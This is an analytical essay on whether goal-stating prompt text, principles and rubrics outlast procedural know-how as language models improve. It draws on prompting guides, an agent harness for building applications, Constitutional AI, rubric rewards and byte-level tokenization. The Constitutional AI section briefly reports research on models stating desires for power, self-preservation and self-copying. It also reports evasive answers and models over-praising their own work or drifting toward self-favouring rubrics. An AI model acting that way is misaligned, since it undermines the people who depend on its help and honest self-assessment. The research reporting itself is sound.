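The guide advises developers to write shorter prompts, but it also adds know-how by including a template for a new procedure. A new feature, Programmatic Tool Calling, lets the model write a short program that calls several tools and processes their results, so the model doesn't have to read every intermediate result. OpenAI recommends that developers name the stage of work the feature applies to, the tools it may call, the limit on retries, and the work that should stay outside it, rather than rely on a general instruction to use it efficiently.

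### Goals that the model can guess

Better models can also make parts of the goal text unnecessary. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at inferring a user's underlying goal from context. Small models released at the same time as large ones need more help with both the goal and the method. For GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI recommends longer and more explicit prompts, with the full order of steps where tools or side effects matter. It also recommends specifying how to handle an ambiguous request, how long the answer should be, and whether to end with a question.

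For example, a manager might ask for a summary of a customer's complaint, wanting to know whether the customer is still owed money. A large model will probably infer this, so the manager can leave it out of the prompt even though it is part of the goal. A small model may need to be told. The prompt still has to include choices that a competent stranger would get wrong, such as the online shop's decision to count seven quiet days as success.

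Developers can also drop a goal because the model's default already matches it. GPT-5.6 was more concise than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI suggested checking whether instructions such as "Be concise" were still useful. That instruction states a goal because it describes the result the developer wants. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as tending toward detailed, formatted responses. *Using GPT-6.2* describes its successor as more concise and direct, and again suggests revisiting the instruction. A developer who wanted brevity throughout and deleted the line for GPT-5.6 would have wanted it back for GPT-6 and could have deleted it again for GPT-6.2. The developer needed the line only when OpenAI had trained the model to a different default.

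### The example prompts for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

The GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 guides contain 19 example prompts between them. The labels in the last column are based on the substitution test, and several are judgement calls.

| Subject of the example prompt | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to act, ask or stop | 3 | 3 | Mostly goal |
| Which instructions take priority, and how to report a conflict | 2 | 0 | Goal |
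| Writing style and legibility | 4 | 3 | Goal |
| Coding conventions | 0 | 1 | Mixed |
| Look and content of web pages | 0 | 1 | Goal |
| Delegating work to other agents | 1 | 0 | Know-how |
| How much to test | 1 | 0 | Mostly know-how |

The delegation prompt tells GPT-6 to hand work to other agents whenever that could save time or improve quality. A better model would recognize those occasions by itself. The testing prompt tells GPT-6 not to write tests for reversible, low-impact changes, and to broaden its testing only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. The coding prompt for GPT-6.2 combines a preference for readable code with advice about reusing existing logic and a rule on when to skip new tests.

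Only two of the 19 prompts are mainly know-how, but this is limited support for the hypothesis because the examples aren't a sample of what developers write. OpenAI chose them to correct behaviour that it had noticed in these models and that some users might not want. The prompt of a working refund agent would probably contain much more procedure.

The corrections also reverse from one model to the next. Kotha and colleagues reproduce instructions used with GPT-5 on a programming benchmark, telling the model to verify its changes "extremely thoroughly". GPT-6 Astra was already so thorough that OpenAI offers a prompt to make it test less on small tasks. Hand-written advice about testing therefore lasted from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 and, like a rewritten principle, counts as having survived even though its content reversed.

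Instructions to keep working have a similar history. OpenAI supplied a block for GPT-5 telling the model to continue until it had completely resolved the request, and versions of it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 was so persistent that OpenAI shifted its advice to limits, such as having the model ask before making purchases or changing anything outside the task. GPT-6 Astra was more likely to stop and ask questions, so OpenAI again supplied text urging the model to finish the job, and did the same for GPT-6.2.

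These prompts mix two kinds of instruction. Some record decisions that somebody has to make, such as how often an agent may interrupt its user and what it may do without permission. Others tell the model things that a sufficiently capable one wouldn't need to be told, such as to fix the whole bug, since nearly everyone who asks for a bug fix wants that. The reminder to fix the whole bug has still survived several generations of models, apparently because each model has different default behavior rather than because the models lack skill.

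Detailed recipes have fared worse. According to advice for GPT-6 Astra collected by the newsletter The Code, skills files written as elaborate recipes can now worsen results they used to improve. The same files may still help OpenAI's smaller models, so a team whose members use several models can't simply delete them.

### A harness for building applications

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described taking an agent harness apart piece by piece. The harness was meant to get Claude models to build complete applications over several hours without help.

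The engineer began with web page design, where Claude's pages worked but looked bland. Asking whether a page is beautiful doesn't produce consistent answers, so the engineer wrote four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether there are signs of deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and habits typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
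- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast and other technical details are sound.
- Functionality: whether people can understand the page and complete their tasks without guessing.

One agent, the generator, built the page. Another, the evaluator, opened it in a browser, scored it on the criteria and wrote a critique for the generator. They repeated this 5 to 15 times. The engineer used separate agents because models tend to praise their own work, and found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of itself. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgement closer to the engineer's own.

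The four criteria are goal components, but they also supplied some know-how. The engineer gave them to the generator as well, and even its first attempts, before any critique, were better than pages made with no prompting. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages toward a similar look, which the engineer hadn't fully anticipated. The weights also depended on the model's strengths. Anthropic gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. If a later model were original by default, originality would get less weight by the same reasoning, even though the engineer would want it just as much.

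For whole applications, the engineer added a planner, which turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on a sprint contract, a document defining what would count as done. The evaluator then used the running program as a person would, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

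The engineer tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.5 on a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games, and gave the same request to a single agent. The harness cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness's version had a playable game, though one level had a wall the engineer couldn't jump past.

### Removing resets and sprints

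The engineer first removed context resets, which came from an older harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. To prevent this, the older harness cleared the window and started a new agent with written notes on the state of the work. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer relied instead on compaction, in which the same agent continues with a summary of its earlier work.

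Test results reported by Anthropic help explain why compaction could replace the hand-designed reset. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction it was allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, because the newer models were better at choosing what to remember. The change fits the hypothesis, since a general method that improves with the model replaced a hand-designed one.

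Removing the sprints was less straightforward. The engineer first cut the harness back radically, but couldn't reproduce the earlier performance or tell which components had mattered. The engineer then tried removing one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, advertised as better at planning and able to work coherently for longer, and the engineer removed the sprints. Asked to build a browser-based music production program, the generator then worked coherently for more than two hours. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

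The engineer kept the evaluator, but had it inspect the program after the generator had finished instead of after every sprint. It still found serious gaps, such as clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline and a record button that didn't record. But the engineer found that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

That finding doesn't fit a simple contrast between goals and know-how, because the evaluator contained both the criteria a program had to meet and know-how about testing it. When a model reliably meets a standard, checking its work against that standard changes nothing, and a developer who wants to save money may remove the standard along with the check. The sprints and the evaluator both lost their usefulness because the model had become reliable enough without them.

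### When a model writes the specification

The planner fits the hypothesis even less well. The older harness needed a detailed specification from the user, but in the new one the planner expanded the sentence about video games into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound effects, animation and an AI-assisted level designer. The generator and evaluator then wrote the detailed success criteria themselves, including 27 for the level editor sprint alone.

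In this harness, people stopped writing the main goal component, the product specification, while a know-how component, the planning step, lasted. A product specification is about as clear a statement of a developer's goals as software engineering has. It was displaced, if displacement means that people no longer write the component. The planning step is know-how because a more capable model would plan without a separate agent. It stayed after the move to Opus 4.6 because, without it, the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features.

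One could reply that the user's real goal was the one-sentence request, and that the 16 features were the planner's guesses at how to meet it. The user would perhaps have accepted many other game makers. The engineer had also told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so a person still set the general direction. On this reading the hypothesis holds, but it applies to only a sentence or two. If the features were guesses, the wrong ones would also be hard to detect, because an evaluator that checks the program against the specification will approve a feature nobody wanted.

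The engineer also added know-how for Opus 4.6. Each application was supposed to include an AI agent that could operate it through tools, but the techniques for building such agents were so recent that Claude's training data contained little about them. The engineer had to revise the prompt repeatedly before the generator built the agents correctly. The next model may have learned these techniques from newer text, but by then there will probably be others to explain. This could continue for as long as people invent methods faster than developers train models on them.

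An Anthropic engineer draws a similar conclusion about harnesses in general. In the engineer's view, better models move the range of useful harness designs toward harder tasks without shrinking it, and developers find new ways of combining agents for those tasks.

Results from OpenAI also show that a strong model can still depend heavily on its harness. In *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games. The same model scored 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens, when the harness added compaction and carried the model's reasoning over from one turn to the next. OpenAI supplies both features and trained the model to work with them, so application developers have less scaffolding to write, but OpenAI's engineers still had to design these features. When developers delete their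 own scaffolding, the know-how moves to another part of the pipeline, as it does when expert-written training examples replace an instruction.

### A fairer test

None of this is a controlled test of whether goals outlast know-how. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and they benefit if customers believe that a new model needs less work than the last. Their guides openly describe the models' awkward defaults, which makes them more credible. But OpenAI doesn't report running the same labelled prompts on GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, and the Anthropic evidence comes from one engineer and a few applications. The version with sprints built a game maker with Opus 4.5, and the version without them built a music program with Opus 4.6, so the model, the task and the harness all changed together.

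The evidence that know-how gets dropped as models improve is strongest for fixed sequences of steps in tasks the model can already do. OpenAI recommends removing such sequences unless every step is required, and the engineer at Anthropic stopped dividing work into sprints once Opus 4.6 could work without them. Cursor's trouble with GPT-5 came from a general instruction to be thorough, so it shows that outdated know-how can do harm, but not that fixed sequences do. The evidence that goal text lasts is much weaker, since developers could drop requests for brevity, hand the specification to a planner and skip the evaluator on easy tasks.

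A better experiment would use a few dozen realistic tasks, with prompts whose lines several people had labelled in advance as goals or know-how. For each task, the researchers would run the full prompt, a version without the know-how and a version without the goals on several generations of models. They would score the results against what the person who set the task wanted, using criteria that the models never saw. The results would support the hypothesis if, for example, deleting the know-how lowered the score by 12 points with the oldest model and 2 with the newest, while deleting the goals lowered it by about 15 with both.

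The result would depend on the choice of tasks. Strong models would guess ordinary goals, such as a program that runs without errors, so the goal text would seem unnecessary. But even the best model would do badly without that text if the tasks involved unusual choices, such as a shop's decision to lose a sale rather than send a second email. The experiment would need both kinds of task, in roughly the proportions that developers meet in their work.

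## Do principles and rubrics persist once models can write them?

Anthropic's planner agent took over a goal component for one application when it turned a one-sentence request into a full specification. Developers also state goals when they train a model, mainly in written principles and rubrics. The principles, also called a constitution or model specification, describe how the model should behave in general, while a rubric is usually more specific. Since 2022, models have taken over much of the work of applying these texts and, increasingly, of writing them.

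### How principles returned to training

In the backflip experiment, people conveyed the goal by choosing between clips instead of writing a reward function. Developers later used the same method on language models, typically with tens of thousands of choices between answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues objected in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can read so many choices and summarise what a model would learn from them. The Anthropic team wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and had a model apply them.

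Training began with a model that had learned only to be helpful. It answered prompts that people had written to draw out harmful replies. When one prompt asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it named an app that would do it. The researchers then gave the model one of the principles and asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer. In the new answer, the model advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. After up to four rounds, with a randomly chosen principle each time, the researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

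In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the fresh model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them using a principle. Under one principle, the feedback model had to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If it gave answer A a probability of 80%, the training target for that pair was 0.8. The researchers trained a reward model, which they called a preference model, on 182,831 of these machine comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

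Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, which the older human labels had rewarded. Still, people now wrote the standard for harm instead of judging individual answers, so a hand-written goal component had replaced a learned one, the reverse of what happened with the backflips.

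The team also tested some of the know-how in the method. Writing a critique before revising, a technique for revising well, helped small models but made little difference to large ones. Both versions, with and without the critique, kept the instruction to revise, which names the kinds of content to remove. This fits the hypothesis. However, having a model reason step by step before it compares answers is also know-how, and it helped larger models more, which doesn't fit the hypothesis.

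Using more of the principles didn't make the revised answers less harmful, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make them more varied. Models trained for too long added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts, so the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. A principle written to correct one model's behavior is partly know-how, even though it appears in a document about goals.

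### One principle instead of many

If extra principles add so little, a single general one might be enough. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested this on subtler behaviour than insults or dangerous advice. They wrote four principles against each of five traits: stating a desire for power, stating a desire for self-preservation, stating a desire to make copies of oneself, favouring risk, and insisting on an identity of one's own. The general alternative was that a model should do what is best for humanity, which they phrased in nine ways. One version was the question of which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

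In the cleanest comparison, two preference models learned from the same questions and the same pairs of answers, but one model's labels were based on a general principle and the other's on specific ones. The test was whether each model scored the harmless answer higher on nine sets of about 1,000 questions. One question asked whether the model would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. The model trained with the general principle did nearly as well as the other on some traits and only slightly worse on average.

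It worked only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. Smaller preference models could use it to recognise plainly harmful answers, but did poorly on most of the subtler traits. At 175 billion, a preference model trained on a broader set of questions was better at spotting conventional harm than one trained on human labels, although none of the nine phrasings mentioned insults or crime.

This looks like know-how becoming unnecessary as models grow. If a model understands why an AI that seeks power would be bad for people, a separate rule against seeking power adds little. The specific principles were guesses about what serves humanity, compared with the general one. Under indirect normativity, one paragraph might similarly replace a hundred pages of such guesses.

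The general principle did worst on identity. With it, the preference model favoured the answer that didn't insist on an AI's own identity only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. Thoughtful people could want an AI to answer either way, so the developer has to choose, and a model can't work out that choice from a general principle. The rule about identity is therefore a goal component by the substitution test, and it is the one the general principle failed to replace. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, though one trait is thin evidence.

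A model trained with only the general principle as its reward grew evasive after about 250 steps. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting trusted human experts. It apparently hadn't learned from "best for humanity" that people also want an answer. The researchers then added 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness. The resulting model was about as helpful as one trained on the principles from 2022 and almost as harmless, and it expressed less interest in power and survival.

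Both versions declined to say whether a country should welcome immigrants, although no principle had asked for political neutrality. Kundu and colleagues call this kind of gap a potentially huge problem, because the model decides what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation presumably comes from its training text and is likely to vary with culture, language and era. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares the problem to that of a judge applying a general rule to a case its drafters never imagined, and adds that a bias picked up from training text may be hard to notice before the model is in use. A developer who cuts the document to one sentence keeps a hand-written goal component, but the training text then determines how the model handles most cases.

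### Principles drawn from people's choices

The largest developers still use documents longer than one sentence. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in 2026, and OpenAI maintains its Model Spec. Written principles have therefore stayed in the pipeline through about four years of rapid model improvement, which is evidence for the hypothesis.

Companies have reasons to publish principles that are unrelated to training, such as telling customers and regulators what to expect, so a document's survival doesn't show that the model would behave worse without it. A developer would have to train the same model with and without the text to find out. The document's survival also doesn't show who wrote it, and models can now do some of the writing.

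Inverse Constitutional AI reverses Constitutional AI by starting with people's choices between answers and having a language model write principles that would explain them. This turns the choices into text, whereas the usual reward model absorbs them into a network that nobody can read. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups the method with others that use a fixed set of principles.

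*C3AI* (2025) uses preference data to select from principles that people have already written. Using 300 conversations, it cut 58 Anthropic principles to 15. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so the method doesn't just keep one principle per subject. The selection also depends on the conversations, so if none of the 300 had raised a rare but serious danger, the data would have given little reason to keep the principle about it.

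Developers can also get principles by asking the public how a model should behave. Anthropic (2023) collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes this way and turned them into 75 principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a system that learns candidate principles from such statements, because millions of people might contribute views that repeat or contradict one another.

People still supply the choices, statements or votes, but whoever condenses them also makes decisions. Suppose 600 people say a model should never lie and 400 say a white lie can be kind. "Be honest" would reflect the majority view, while "Be honest, except where a small untruth spares someone's feelings" would also accommodate the minority. The votes don't settle whether a minority of that size should get an exception, so if a model writes the final sentence, the model makes that decision.

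### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution gives criteria for all requests, and a rubric gives the criteria that matter for one request or one kind of task. In Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues' *Rubricon* (2026), the score of an answer is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ) / (sum of the positive weights).

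Here vₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Another language model checks the criteria one at a time. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward.

Suppose a customer tells the online shop that a vase arrived broken, and its rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers a refund or a replacement | 5 | Yes | No |
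| Explains how to send a photo of the damage | 3 | No | Yes |
| Apologises | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

With equal weights, the answers would tie at 0.67. Some rubrics also use negative weights. If this one deducted 3 points for blaming the courier, and answer A did that, A's score would fall to 0.33 and B would win. The shop therefore sets its priorities through the weights as much as through the wording.

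Good rubrics are expensive because each request may need its own. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a dataset with expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce. But a constitution is a single document, so a company can afford to write it by hand even if a model could do the job almost as well.

### Learning rubrics from people's choices

Choosing between two answers takes less work than writing criteria, so several teams have tried to derive criteria from people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for generated and edited images. Given two images and a person's preference between them, a model writes five rubrics that would each explain the choice. The system then checks whether a judge using each rubric picks the same image as the person. If not, the model revises that rubric, and the system discards it after a set number of failures. The model merges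 the rubrics that pass into a single rubric for the whole task.

The check is weak because each rubric has to explain only the pair it came from. "Prefer the image with the red bicycle" would pass if only the preferred image happened to have one. The merged rubric still worked on new images, raising the judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points over the same judges without a rubric. From the weakest judge to the strongest, the average gain over four tests was 4.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 3.8 for GPT-5 and 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Know-how should help strong models less, so this suggests that much of the rubric was know-how, though three judges are too few to establish a trend.

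Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write a rubric for each research question. At least three of their 16 experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority decided which report was better. During training, the rubric writer earned 1 if its rubric gave the preferred report a higher score, and lost 1 if it didn't. It earned more if another model rated the rubric itself highly. The researchers then tested the rubrics on pairs that they had held back:

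| Who wrote the rubric | Agreement with the experts |
| --- | --- |
| People, as a general rubric for all reports | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without further training | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, without further training | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on another model's ratings | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the experts' choices | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on both | 65.7% |

The general human-written rubric did no better than chance. A rubric written by an expert for each question would have been a fairer comparison, but Lv and colleagues consider that impractical on a large scale. Training on another model's ratings raised Qwen's score by 3.0 points, and training on the experts' choices raised it by 6.3. So people's judgements still contained something that the models couldn't supply.

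Lv and colleagues regard 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other, as a practical upper limit. The true limit is probably higher, because the rubric has to predict the majority's verdict, not one expert's opinion. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If the rest split two to one, the average expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting that expert's own vote. Model-written rubrics may therefore have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

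The learned rubrics also worked well as a reward. A research agent trained with them scored 49.3 on a benchmark of long reports, up from 41.8 without this training. It scored 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 with the general human rubric.

### Rubrics without human labels

Rubricon compares answers from a stronger model and a weaker one instead of relying on people's choices. Tkachenko and colleagues collected five answers to each request from GPT-5.1 and three from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then drafted five rubrics. Each criterion's edge is the share of the stronger model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's answers that do. If four of the five GPT-5.1 answers and one of the three Llama answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

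The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds useful criteria from the other four. It also tests the rubric on deliberately bad answers that it writes, and adds criteria for any faults the rubric misses. It then deletes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy, and repeats the adding and deleting.

The researchers ranked answers from eight other models twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert-written one. They measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rubricon averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, a relative improvement of 9% over the best rival generator, RRD, which averaged 0.393. Rubricon's rankings were still far from matching those produced with the experts' rubrics.

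The team also used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They tested the trained model on 500 other prompts, using criteria written by physicians. It scored 4.5% higher than the same model trained with RRD's rubrics, and 20.5% higher than before training. They didn't train a version on the physicians' rubrics, so it isn't clear how much is lost by letting a model write the criteria.

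Rubricon also had some human help. It received an expert-written example answer on HealthBench and experts' reasoning on a benchmark of finance and law. RRD received the same material. On a benchmark of everyday consumer questions, neither system had such help, and Rubricon still scored highest, at 0.385. The next best system there, an agent that could build the rubric in any way, scored 0.333.

The edge probably also reflects human preferences. Rubricon assumes that whatever GPT-5.1 does more often than Llama is better, and GPT-5.1 presumably does some of those things because OpenAI trained it to give answers people like. But if stronger models also tend to write longer answers, a criterion that rewards length could have a high edge even if nobody wants longer answers.

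The generator that Lv and colleagues had trained on experts' choices, one of the systems compared with Rubricon, averaged only 0.246, or 0.300 when given the same example answers and reference material as Rubricon. But it was a much smaller model than GPT-5.1, and it had been trained on comparisons of long research reports, which differ from most of the benchmark tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human choices are unnecessary.

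### Generic and lenient criteria

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that a model simply asked for a rubric tends to write about surface qualities such as clarity and coherence. A criterion like "The answer warns against taking these two drugs together" is much more useful than "The answer is well organised", which could appear in any rubric, but the model has to know about the drugs to write it. Mei and colleagues therefore have the model search for facts and common mistakes before it writes the criteria. This adds knowledge without changing the goal, which suggests that generic rubrics lack know-how.

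Leniency in rubrics is harder to classify. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to reward agents for using tools safely while still getting their work done. On a sample of 200 tasks, it compared rubrics from three models with human-revised rubrics. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because reviewers had corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the revised ones.

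Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out unnecessary files. A lenient criterion might require the agent to delete only files that look unused, while a strict one would require it to ask first. Whoever wrote the lenient criterion may not know how often such guesses go wrong, and a better model would supply that knowledge. But the writer may also think that losing an occasional file is acceptable if it means fewer interruptions. That is a different view of what the agent should do, and better models wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

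### Has a goal component been displaced?

Rubrics, which state what counts as a good answer, appear to persist, but models now often write them in place of people. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user supplies only a request for a piece of writing. A model with 4 billion parameters writes the rubric, which people can still read, and another model writes the text.

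*Writer-R1* also supports the opposite reading. During training, the system uses each rubric both as the reward and as guidance in the writer's prompt. Anthropic used its criteria for web pages in a similar way, and they improved even the first drafts. A skilled author wouldn't need most of this guidance, so by the substitution test it is know-how. Much of a medical rubric is know-how too, because a better doctor, asked only to give a patient good advice, would already know which drugs to warn about.

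On this second reading, the goal is now a level up, in the human judgements that researchers use to decide whether a generator works. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measures agreement with people's choices between images, Lv and colleagues used experts' votes, and Tkachenko and colleagues used expert rubrics. Once people supply such a standard, a model can learn to write criteria that meet it, just as it could learn the shop's list of criteria for good replies.

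Some criteria do record real choices, though. Loye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B without the criteria about what the agent enters into its tools. Its safety score rose from 84.1 to 90.3, while its score for using tools correctly fell from 79.5 to 75.7. Someone still has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the less accurate tool use. Similarly, the experts in the study by Lv and colleagues agreed less often about reports on the arts and daily life than about those on law and science. When judgments depend on taste, a majority vote among three people may only record which preference was more common.

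The know-how reading is probably right about most individual criteria, but it would be unfair to use it to defend the hypothesis. Rubrics counted as goal components from the start, and relabeling them as know-how once models can write them fits the labels to the outcome. The claim that people will keep writing goal components as a class by hand is therefore weaker. The narrower claim, that people will keep supplying the top-level standard, has not been refuted, but mostly because nearly all these researchers kept a human standard and so didn't test it.

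### Improvement with no human reference

Testing the narrower claim would require a generator that keeps improving without any human reference. Mei and colleagues come fairly close. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write rubrics for 1,000 tasks and trained it on them. The improved model wrote the rubrics for the next round. After three rounds, it did better on tests of expert reasoning than a version trained on rubrics from GPT-5. It scored 85.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

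Exams like MMLU have answer keys, so this result is stronger evidence about know-how than about goals. Benchmarks built by other people also revealed a problem that the researchers might otherwise have missed. After the first round, the model was better at reasoning but worse at research tasks, though later rounds largely reversed the decline.

Shan and Shao warn that criteria can drift when the rubrics and the model evolve together. Suppose a model's first rubrics slightly favour confident answers. Training makes the model more confident, and it then writes rubrics that favour confidence a little more. Its scores on its own rubrics would rise every round, while its users might trust it less and less.

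A more decisive experiment would start with two copies of the same model. One would learn to write rubrics from people's choices, and the other would learn without any human reference. Both would train for several rounds with the same amount of compute. New judges would then compare their answers without knowing which copy produced them.

The tasks should include some on which informed people agree, such as which drugs are dangerous together, and others that depend on an organisation's own choices, such as how bluntly a clinic wants its assistant to discuss a poor prognosis. If the copy without human guidance matched the guided copy on both kinds of task, that would be strong evidence that models can take over the goals in a rubric as well as the know-how. If it matched on drugs but did worse on prognoses, the know-how reading would hold only for the first kind of criterion. The researchers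 could then give the unguided copy one paragraph about the clinic's policy and see how much of the gap closed.

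## Which know-how has lasted, and does another property predict displacement better?

Models are taking over writing rubrics, which state goals, while people still design by hand some components that only supply know-how. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, have lasted through every generation of leading models so far. Skills files, which give agents written instructions for particular kinds of work, became more common in 2025 and 2026, when the hypothesis would have predicted fewer of them. If another property explains why these components have lasted, it might also explain the cases that fit the hypothesis.

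### Tokenizers and models that read bytes

Computers store text as bytes, one for a plain English letter and three for a typical Chinese character. Most language models read these bytes grouped into units called tokens. A method called byte-pair encoding starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare surname may need five. The vocabulary is built before the model is trained, and training doesn't change it.

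A tokenizer is know-how by the substitution test, because a good enough learner could work out for itself which bytes belong together. It mainly saves computation. A token averages about four bytes, so a model that reads bytes takes about four times as many steps over the same text.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) replaces the fixed vocabulary with groups of bytes called patches. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch begins wherever the uncertainty passes a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the rest is easy once the "M" is there. The large model runs only once per patch, so it uses less compute where the text is predictable.

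With 8 billion parameters and equal training compute, this model averaged 61.1 on seven tests, and a model using the tokenizer from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 averaged 60.0. On a test of spelling and editing words, they scored 54.1 and 27.5 respectively. Token models did better when training was short. In runs where both kinds of model needed the same compute to run, the byte models overtook the token models at 2.5 to 3 times the compute-optimal amount of training text for the token models.

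People still wrote the rule about uncertainty and chose the threshold. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, had the model learn the boundaries too. Their H-Net turns each byte into a list of numbers, adjusts the lists, and measures how similar neighbouring ones are on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability of a boundary is

p = ½(1 − similarity),

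and H-Net draws a boundary wherever p is at least 0.5. Training shapes these numbers along with the rest of the model, so it can move the boundaries to where they help prediction. A two-stage version then groups the groups.

Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a 1.3-billion-parameter token model, using the same text and compute. The two-stage H-Net overtook the token model after 30 billion bytes and finished with an average of 58.2 on seven tests, against the token model's 55.5. The designers still set a target for the average chunk length. Training with their code could also be up to twice as slow as training a standard model.

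In English, a hand-written rule did almost as well. A version that simply started a new chunk after each space or similar character averaged 57.1, while the one-stage learned version averaged 56.2 and had mostly learned to put its boundaries at spaces anyway. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and there the two-stage H-Net needed 0.703 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 0.748 for the rule about spaces and 0.740 for a tokenizer. (Lower is better.)

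Both designs moved some know-how from the tokenizer into the structure of the network. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) left out most of that structure and trained fairly ordinary models on bytes, with a few aids such as extra inputs for short strings of bytes. Their byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of compute.

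Wang and colleagues also examined what the byte model had learned. When it copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly focused on a few positions near the ends of words. When the researchers made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes each, without retraining, its test scores barely changed. A similar change badly damaged a token model. The byte model had apparently formed its own units of text, so a model can learn what a tokenizer supplies, but doing so takes extra computation.

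### Why leading models still use tokens

A byte model can do worse than a token model even with a helpful structure. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two 350-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One used a tokenizer and the other read fixed patches of four bytes. The token model needed 5% fewer bits per byte overall and 9% fewer on code. It also recalled more facts, while the byte model was better at manipulating characters. The gap in bits per byte more than halved between 2 and 10 billion bytes of training, so a longer run might have changed the result.

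Bits per byte is also a less neutral measure than many researchers assume. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that a tokenizer can lower the figure even when the model has learned nothing. A byte model that treats all 256 values as equally likely scores exactly 8 bits per byte. A model that treats 24,000 tokens as equally likely needs about 14.6 bits per token, which is only 3.6 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. Among 85 trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte was also only weakly related to scores on four benchmarks. Benchmark scores are therefore a better guide than bits per byte to whether byte models have caught up, and they favour the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net by one to three points.

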